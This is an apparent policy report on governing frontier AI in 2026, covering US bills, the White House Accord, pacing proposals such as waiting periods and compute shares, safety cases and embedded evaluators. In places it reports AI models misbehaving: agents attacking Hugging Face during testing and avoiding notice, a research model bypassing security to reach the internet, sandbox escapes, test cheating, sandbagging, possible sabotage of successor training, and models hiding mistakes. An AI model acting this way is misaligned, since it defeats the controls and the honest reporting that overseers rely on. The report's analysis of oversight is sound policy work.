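- Trahan is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian part of the government instead of the security agencies.
- The senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department on 24 September, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.
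- Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Critics of the ban say its list of precursor traits is too broad. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, a November article in *Reason* magazine, makes that case in its title. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Sanders still wants the full ban, and in a Senate speech in early December he called AI a national emergency.

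All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats' gains in the November elections may change what passes. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

### The White House Accord

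The federal government responded to the summer's incidents mainly with an agreement that has no legal force. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, did not sign.

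Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company is supposed to establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
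3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

The accord is a promise that creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no limit on the speed of development, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The auditors report to the company's own board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to tell the government or the public what they find. At OpenAI, employees had warned executives about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face. The fourth layer might have allowed such a warning to bypass the executives and reach the directors, but outsiders would still have had no way to know about it.

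Trump called the agreement "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. A *Newsweek* commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objected that morality is a poor way to regulate a potentially devastating technology.

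The signatories reached the accord quickly because they skipped most of the steps that make lawmaking slow. They didn't need a vote, a regulator or an agreed definition of a breach, which is also why nobody can enforce the accord.

### The view that governance cannot keep up

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thinks Congress can take several years to act, and AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in that time. He thinks even recent policymakers, who are more willing to act, are at least a year behind.

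Amodei's account of Anthropic's past lobbying illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, which he cites. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to help people make biological weapons one day, but it didn't know what form the risk would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real danger. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose more, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, in the hope that the evidence would lead to better rules later. Amodei believes that evidence now exists, chiefly in the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

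Waiting for evidence, as this strategy does, uses up time that lawmakers need. If the decisive evidence came in April 2026, a law would be in force by April 2027 at California's pace and by July 2029 at the EU's. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, any ordinary statute will probably come too late, though a three-year process may be tolerable if progress is slower.

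Chatham House is more pessimistic about international rules. The United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential models. Governments also lack the money and expertise to check what companies tell them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, while Anthropic's compute alone costs about $770 million a week at the rate described earlier. Chatham House therefore expects lasting global governance to emerge, if at all, from a crisis that makes doing nothing worse than cooperating.

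The events of 2026 give this prediction limited support. A scandal over sexual images led to a European ban within months. The attack on Hugging Face led to a voluntary accord and a hotline, but nobody was hurt and most of the public saw no damage. A crisis large enough to produce a treaty might also be too large to recover from, so relying on one is a bad plan, even if the prediction is right.

### The view that there is time

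Narayanan and Kapoor reach the opposite conclusion because they measure a different delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around them. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but the survey estimates that they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption of AI is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators, insurers and courts already restrict its use.

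On this view, lawmakers should compare their speed with that of AI adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand many kinds of harm instead of trying to predict and prevent one catastrophe. Strengthening cyber defences is one example.

Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, and Naam's comparison suggests AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than in METR's tests. Even Amodei worries that rules will delay AI's benefits. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and he fears AI will produce more candidates than regulators can handle.

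Other evidence points to fast adoption. Anthropic's revenue is growing fast, and Claude now writes most of the company's code. But Anthropic sells to programmers and employs many of them, so this is weak evidence about how quickly hospitals or schools will adopt AI. It does suggest that the old pattern of slow adoption may not hold inside the companies that build AI, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

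The July attack is a bigger problem for the normal-technology view, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested and did harm before customers had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure. But slow adoption gives lawmakers no extra time to deal with laboratory accidents, or with a few criminals who can use the technology whether or not anyone else adopts it.

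Lawmakers probably have time to write good rules on hiring, lending and medical devices, but much less time for rules on training and testing frontier models. The EU's timetable happens to reflect this difference, since the Omnibus postponed the rules for the first group and kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

### Slowness as a protection

Slow lawmaking also has defenders, who can point to the AI Act. If the EU had passed the Commission's proposal within a year, the law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared a few months later. The delay gave lawmakers time to see products like ChatGPT and write rules for them. California's veto likewise led to a narrower bill that leading companies could accept.

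Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that governments have grave powers and usually shouldn't use them hastily. He also thinks regulators often know too little to judge complicated economic trade-offs. A bad law can be hard to remove once companies have spent money complying with it and officials have built careers enforcing it, so the Collingridge dilemma applies to laws as well as to technologies.

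The argument for waiting is weaker when a mistake cannot be undone. Waiting improved the AI Act because the harm from early chatbots was small and lawmakers could learn from it. Taking longer also does not guarantee a better result. After five years of work, the EU had to postpone many of its rules because the standards were not ready.

### When rules came quickly

Governments and scientists have sometimes acted much faster, and before anyone was hurt. In a July 1974 letter, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US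 National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

Few laboratories did this research, and most American ones depended on public grants, which the institutes could withhold from anyone who broke the rules. Nobody yet sold a product based on it. The scientists who asked for the pause could also carry it out, because they ran the experiments. The Asilomar rules were also easy to reverse, and the institutes relaxed them within a few years when the feared diseases did not appear. AI researchers made a similar appeal in the July 2026 statement on pacing, but most signatories work for companies that decide what they build and have promised investors rapid growth. The government doesn't fund frontier training, so it cannot stop that training by withdrawing a grant.

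The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent for international rules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Governments took little joint action for the next decade. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and countries signed the treaty 28 months later, in September 1987.

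A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits because it expected to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. It began with modest cuts to CFCs and let members tighten them as the science improved. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could similarly use access to chips as a reward for joining an AI treaty. But nobody has a substitute that offers the benefits of more capable AI without the danger. Governments also agreed on how to measure ozone, while researchers still dispute what an AI model's time horizon means.

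Aviation is Amodei's preferred model. American aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because frightened passengers would not fly, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people, Congress took two years to create what became the Federal Aviation Administration. The final bill took only three months to become law, because further collisions in the spring of 1958 had removed most of the opposition.

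AI companies, like airlines, need public trust, and several are asking for regulation. But aviation became safe because investigators studied one crash after another and regulators changed the rules each time. This worked because each crash was terrible but limited, and because an aircraft design stays in service for decades after inspectors approve it. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so if inspecting a model took as long as inspecting an airliner, approval would often come after the company had stopped using it.

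## Rules designed to keep up with fast-moving AI

Legislators cannot debate a new law for every frontier model, so several proposals from 2026 would set in advance what a developer must do once its AI reaches a certain capability or level of danger. Legislators would vote once, and an agency or outside evaluators would apply the rule to each new model.

### Rules triggered by test results

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes an early scheme of this kind, in which developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies its competitors, who pause related work. The companies study the dangerous ability, put precautions in place and resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. Because a failed test starts the process, nobody has to predict when AI will become dangerous.

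IFP, a think tank, applies the idea to AI that does AI research. Analysts would identify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for it. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff to making automated research safer or to spreading existing AI by serving customers and building applications. The company would lose less than in a full pause because it could still earn money from many of its chips.

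Regulators would need tests they can trust. If a law had required a pause at a time horizon of 24 hours, nobody could have said whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached it, because METR's result depended on how it counted the model's cheating. A developer could also train a model to underperform on the tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To catch this, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that evaluators could briefly train the model on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and that AI auditors could search the company's work for training meant to lower its scores.

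A threshold also achieves little if the company bound by it sets it, measures it and chooses the response. In August, Anthropic estimated that its research speed-up was just under the factor of 2 that its own policy treats as dramatic. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has since said it meets the threshold. New self-imposed limits followed within weeks, but Anthropic can change them.

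### What Amodei would put into law

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

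His November essay turned the plan into five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. A developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and also training or use inside the company, through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.
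3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to regulate AI use inside a company matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. A law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to those agents.

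Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei offers two ways to carry out the fifth principle. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block new models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards a company for improving its safeguards. Under a fixed limit on computing power, a company could not move faster even if its models became safer. But officials can count chips more easily than judge safeguards, so the second option depends more on good evaluators.

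Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Dario Amodei wants the law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants courts to keep holding developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that liability alone is not enough.

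Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the framework to itself. It postponed the main training of its next generation of models from November to January to improve their alignment and protect them better against theft. Constantin reports that it has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse filters, and is moving more than 100 staff into safety and security work. The training delay is a small exception to Mowshowitz's earlier reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow its model development on its own. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

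### Four options from the AI Futures Project

A week after the July statement on pacing, the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing American developers. It thinks the government could impose the simplest at once, with almost no preparation, and then move to rules that work better but are harder to run.

| Option | Example number | What developers must do | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
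| Pause | 100% of computing power for customers | Stop all frontier training and research | Companies can prepare training data beforehand for use afterwards |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Fit capability research into what is left | Most of the extra time comes early, when the danger is lower |
| Age limit on research models | Nine months | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least that long ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
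| Cap on assessed risk | 1% a month | Keep outside estimates of existential risk below the cap | The estimates are matters of judgement |

The AI Futures Project would use either minimum shares or the age limit, but not both. Its members disagree about whether to slow development aggressively now, but agree that companies and the government should try moderate versions immediately, so that people know how to run the stricter ones when they need them.

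### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei would enforce his speed limit with a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During the wait, researchers can test the new model while the company continues its research with older ones.

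annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how an auditor could check such a rule. Developers save many versions of a model as they train it. Before using one for anything except safety testing, the developer would file a *hash* with the auditor, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. The wait would start at ten days from that filing and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to fight a harmful AI that was already loose.

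The wait would apply once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A company could not avoid it by improving its AI in many small steps, because the steps would add up. annawang would let the company keep training during the wait. If training had to stop too, developers would submit fewer versions for testing and save up better methods that could produce a sudden jump in capability when training resumed.

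A wait slows research more when AI is improving faster as a researcher. Suppose AI research labour doubles every *D* days, and research speed rises with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's model. A company restricted to models *L* days old then does research at 2^(−*L*/2*D*) of its full speed. The table gives some results, ignoring any later effect of the slowdown on the doubling time.

| Age of the newest model allowed in research | Labour doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
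|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 99% of full speed | 96% | 92% |
| 60 days | 94% | 84% | 71% |
| 90 days | 92% | 77% | 59% |
| Nine months | 77% | 46% | 21% |

The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is improving fastest, and someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will speed up AI progress has less reason to oppose it. The AI Futures Project gives this as an argument for its nine-month limit. The limit would also give the public access to a new model before the company could use it for internal research, and it would delay any sabotage by a misaligned model of its successor's training.

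Shorter waits achieve much less. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly behind the one being held back. Amodei's waiting period alone would therefore delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the extra year or two he hopes for.

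Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reached a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. He calculated that a 14-day wait for each of six more generations of models would delay the loss of human control by 84 days. The estimate is deliberately generous because it assumes that nothing advances during a wait. He thinks a company that fears it is on course to destroy the world should stop without waiting for its rivals to agree.

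### Reserving computing power for customers and safety

When Gan's developers had to use 25% of their computing power for safety, they put all the rest into capability research. The AI Futures Project's second minimum prevents this by reserving at least 70% of computing power for outside customers. It also keeps revenue coming in, which matters to companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in chip bills.

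That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would add capability gains worth about another 5%. Gan assumes that a company's progress rises with the square root of the computing power it spends on capability research. On that assumption, a company that used to spend half its computing power on this research would move at about 45% of full speed (the square root of 10/50).

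Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because much work is both. The AI Futures Project would instead have companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that secretly used this share to get ahead would pay the full cost of the chips and still have to give its discoveries to its rivals. Companies might respond by keeping their best methods out of these experiments, so the research would reveal less about the models they actually use. The minimum would start at about 5% to limit the damage while everybody learns, and would rise to 25% only if it was producing useful safety work.

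The share for customers needs its own safeguards, because a friendly customer could use the model to produce training data and sell it back to the developer. Developers would have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors inside the company would check this, and employees could report violations.

### Putting a limit on the risk itself

All these rules slow AI by the same amount whether or not a particular model is dangerous. A cap on assessed risk would reward a company for making its AI safer. Several outside groups with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weight for a given group across all companies. A company that caught its model misbehaving could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, adding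 monitors, or choosing a slower design whose reasoning people can follow.

The example of 1% a month is based on judgements that Gan also used: a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed and about 40% under the rule. A 40% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51. Divided equally among three companies over 18 months, that total gives each company 0.95% a month. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the same total would allow each company only 0.57% a month.

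Even 1% is a very high limit. Three companies that stayed exactly at 1% for a year would together create a 30% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project contrasts the limit with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. It also warns that getting down to 1% could be extremely difficult while AI is changing quickly. Gan's earlier result gives one reason, which is that no policy can meet both a ceiling and a deadline if safety research is too unproductive.

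Assessors could also be wrong or give in to pressure from the companies. A government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a fixed share of computing power. The cap would do little to encourage research that produces benefits only years later. METR's published risk report on several developers contained no numerical estimates of the kind this rule would need, so assessors would have almost nothing to build on.

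### Safety cases

A safety case gives assessors a specific claim to review, such as that a developer's staff can use a model for coding without the model escaping their control, along with the developer's evidence and reasoning for it. The assessors look for gaps, and the model stays out of use until they accept the argument. This puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator.

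The arguments a developer can make for an AI's safety change as models improve. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Inability is the easiest to show by testing, but rising capability eventually makes that argument false. Developers then have to rely on controls that the model might learn to defeat, or on its tendency to behave well, which is much harder to test.

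Older industries show how safety cases can go wrong. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Its air force also had one for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the engineers who prepared the document had missed serious dangers, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe and treated the exercise as paperwork. An AI company with a release date has an even stronger reason to assume that its system is safe.

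### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these rules depend on outsiders who can see what a company is really doing. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. Johnson writes that Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, among others.

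In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Since METR now works at both companies, it may be able to judge whether one is taking risks that the other avoids, if both let it use what it has learned.

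Redactions made METR's October assessment at Anthropic hard for outsiders to check, and delayed publication could be an even bigger problem. If a report reaches the government two months after a company starts using a dangerous model, officials learn what happened too late to prevent it.

### What bank supervision has achieved

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to the comparison with banks. Bank supervisors influence banks because the government can back them with serious penalties, while METR can only report what it sees. Amodei's November principles partly answer this objection, since they would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a dangerous model, but the objection holds until Congress passes such a law.

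Bank supervisors appear to make banks safer, though the benefit is easy to overlook because prevented failures get little attention. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared similar American banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention. The banks that received more attention held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

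But supervisors with strong legal powers have also acted too late. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after its assets had tripled in two years. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Federal Reserve official Michael Barr, found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, three times as many as similar banks.

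The supervisors marked down the bank's governance in August 2022 and started preparing an enforcement agreement, but they had not finished it seven months later, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Some staff told the review that a policy change had pressured them to gather more evidence before acting. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task that AI can complete would double about twice in seven months, so a similar delay in supervising a frontier developer would be worse.

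Even supervisors who work inside a company can miss things. JPMorgan Chase had dozens of resident examiners in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6.2 billion. A US Senate subcommittee concluded in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had left important information out of its reports to the regulator, and that examiners had not followed up when the bank broke its own risk limits.

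AI evaluators have an advantage here because they can use AI to search millions of a company's records, and METR's staff reconstructed the actions of some 700 agents after the Hugging Face attack. But better information would not have been enough at Silicon Valley Bank. A law could set a deadline for each serious warning, after which the company would have to stop using the model unless it had fixed the problem. Officials would then have to act to let the company continue, rather than to stop it.

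### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model bypassed security measures and gained limited access to the internet.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the rules that followed. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break the containment to find weaknesses. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

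These episodes show that a frontier developer can stop within days and resume without losing its place in the market, but not that it would accept a pause of many months or stop before something went wrong. An incident triggered the September pause, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

The 35-second halt helps only if somebody with authority orders it. A faster switch would not have helped in May, when OpenAI knew that models were escaping and let the test continue. A rule that halted a job automatically when a model left its sandbox, and required an outside evaluator's consent to restart it, would take the decision to continue away from people working to a deadline.

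### Limits that move with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer limits that change as people learn. In their model, neither a company nor its regulator knows whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. They can learn by expanding it, which is risky because nobody can undo the expansion, or by waiting, which delays any benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is keener to expand because it captures extra gains or escapes some of the harm.

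Koh and Sanguanmoo study a rule that limits how far a company may expand a technology at each date. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it were in charge, using only what it knows, and new evidence changes how fast the limit rises. They prove that no other policy has a better worst case when the regulator cannot tell what the company knows or exactly what it wants. The company may expand more slowly than the limit allows, but because it is more eager than society to expand, it will do so only when society would also gain from caution.

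They also show that, of the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. The company therefore gains nothing by hoping that officials will change their minds. With a fixed promise, such as a two-year pause, the regulator would want to change course if evidence after one year showed that the technology was safe.

The result is limited because the model contains one company and no foreign rival, and assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and fully enforce the cap. The guarantee also depends on how much the regulator knows. An agency that learned nothing between decisions would be guessing at the right speed, so the result strengthens the case for evaluators and public testing.

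### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a simple version of a moving limit in medicine. On 5 October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can write initial prescriptions for acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot's stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

| Patients | What a doctor does |
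|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This limits the harm from its mistakes while doctors learn how often it makes them.

If *n* cases pass without a serious error, officials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 100 patients with no serious errors, the rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500. These thresholds suit acne creams, where a rare mistake usually causes a rash. For a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000, officials would need to keep full review for several thousand patients.

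Utah's approach also lets people benefit from AI without a long wait for certainty. The state had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines, so it could start with decisions doctors had made and then move to new prescriptions. Officials could use the same method for AI in hiring, lending or teaching, provided they were as willing to tighten supervision after bad results as to loosen it after good ones.

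### Dangers that allow no practice

Officials cannot collect a sample of failures when the failure is a catastrophe that people cannot recover from. To have the same 95% confidence that one developer's risk was below 1% a month, they would need 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe, and the developer would have replaced its models dozens of times by then. A good record is therefore very weak evidence about the risk the cap is meant to limit, and it would be a mistake to loosen the rules because nothing terrible has happened.

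Officials can still learn from smaller failures if they resemble the early stages of a larger one. Aviation authorities study near misses as well as crashes, and researchers learned from the attack on Hugging Face how a group of agents can coordinate and avoid notice. Amodei urges every developer to act as though the incident had been its own. Near misses will become less informative if more capable models learn to hide their mistakes, as Anthropic warned investors they might. A month without reported incidents could then mean either that the models were safe or that nobody had noticed their mistakes.

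Loosening limits in stages therefore suits frequent, limited harms, including many kinds of fraud and hacking, where officials can count incidents and respond. For loss of control, a developer should have to give positive evidence that its next model is safe before it proceeds, and the limit should stay in place if the evidence is unclear. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, developers would likewise have to prove their safeguards before each increase in capability, but someone other than the developer would still need to judge the proof.

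Nobody knows how long it would take to gather such evidence. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. A 60- or 90-day wait is much shorter than the lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at about a year. If Lifland is right that many years are needed, no American rule could provide that much time without China's cooperation.

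## What regulation costs, and who might turn it to their advantage

Waiting periods, risk caps and similar rules would have drawbacks even if they worked as intended. Critics who put growth first argue that regulation prevents useful inventions, that large companies use it to keep out smaller ones, and that a government able to halt AI could abuse that power.

### Useful products that never appear

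When a rule prevents a product launch, the loss is hard to see because customers don't miss a product they never had. The loss can also be large. If nobody can predict which products will succeed, a rule that halves the number of launches also halves the number of successes. In medicine, the missing products could have saved lives.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this effect for phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Around that time, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as steeply, so some of the missing apps would have been used. Using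 a model of the app market, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The figure for apps that disappeared is probably too high. Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time, and the number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed when the law took effect. The fall in new apps is better evidence because it happened in both stores. But it began before May 2018, perhaps because developers saw the law coming. And because the law covered developers everywhere who handled Europeans' data, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Their estimate also leaves out any gains in privacy.

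Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, made a clearer comparison using French firms, which must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, once they have 50 employees. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size. When demand for their exports rose, firms generally innovated more, but those just under the threshold responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past it.

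The researchers estimate that these duties act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After 50 years, the slower growth would leave the economy about 5% smaller than it would otherwise be.

The French rules discouraged only small improvements. Firms produced as many radical inventions as before, perhaps because a firm that expects to cross the threshold has reason to aim well beyond it. Aghion and colleagues cite other research that conflicts with this. In one study, strict employment laws reduced radical inventions but did not affect small improvements. In another, American states that strengthened job protection had more innovation.

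### Do these results apply to frontier AI?

Both studies measured burdens on many firms, most of them small, whereas frontier rules would bind only a handful of very large ones. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to spare smaller companies. An AI company just below that line might hesitate to cross it, as French firms did at 49 employees. But a company growing as fast as Anthropic did in the third quarter would go from $400 million to $580 million in three months, and it would be very unlikely to give up that growth to avoid publishing a safety plan.

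The main drawback of pacing, however, is delay rather than paperwork. A waiting period or a cap on research deliberately holds back more capable models, and thousands of other companies build products on those models. A delay at one frontier developer could therefore postpone many products, including some that nobody has thought of yet, at companies the rule does not cover. Critics of pacing can reasonably say that size thresholds do not prevent this.

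Supporters can reply that most of these products would arrive late, whereas many of the apps lost to the GDPR may never arrive. Customers would also keep the models they already have. Gan's estimate of a 13% loss of services over five years is a better guide to the harm than either study, because it is about delay.

### How rules can protect the companies they bind

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

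Compliance has fixed costs. Suppose a law requires 50 specialists who cost $400,000 each, or $20 million a year. That would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A startup with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40% and would probably give up. Licences can have a similar effect, because a newcomer has to wait for permission while established companies keep selling.

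A rule can also exclude rivals without mentioning them. If every developer had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, nobody could legally publish an open-weight model, because its maker cannot recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. That might be a sensible precaution against misuse, but it would also remove the cheapest competitors of the companies now asking for regulation.

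Large companies also help write the rules. Lawmakers have few technical staff, so they ask the companies for advice, and the companies with the most experts and lobbyists can give the most.

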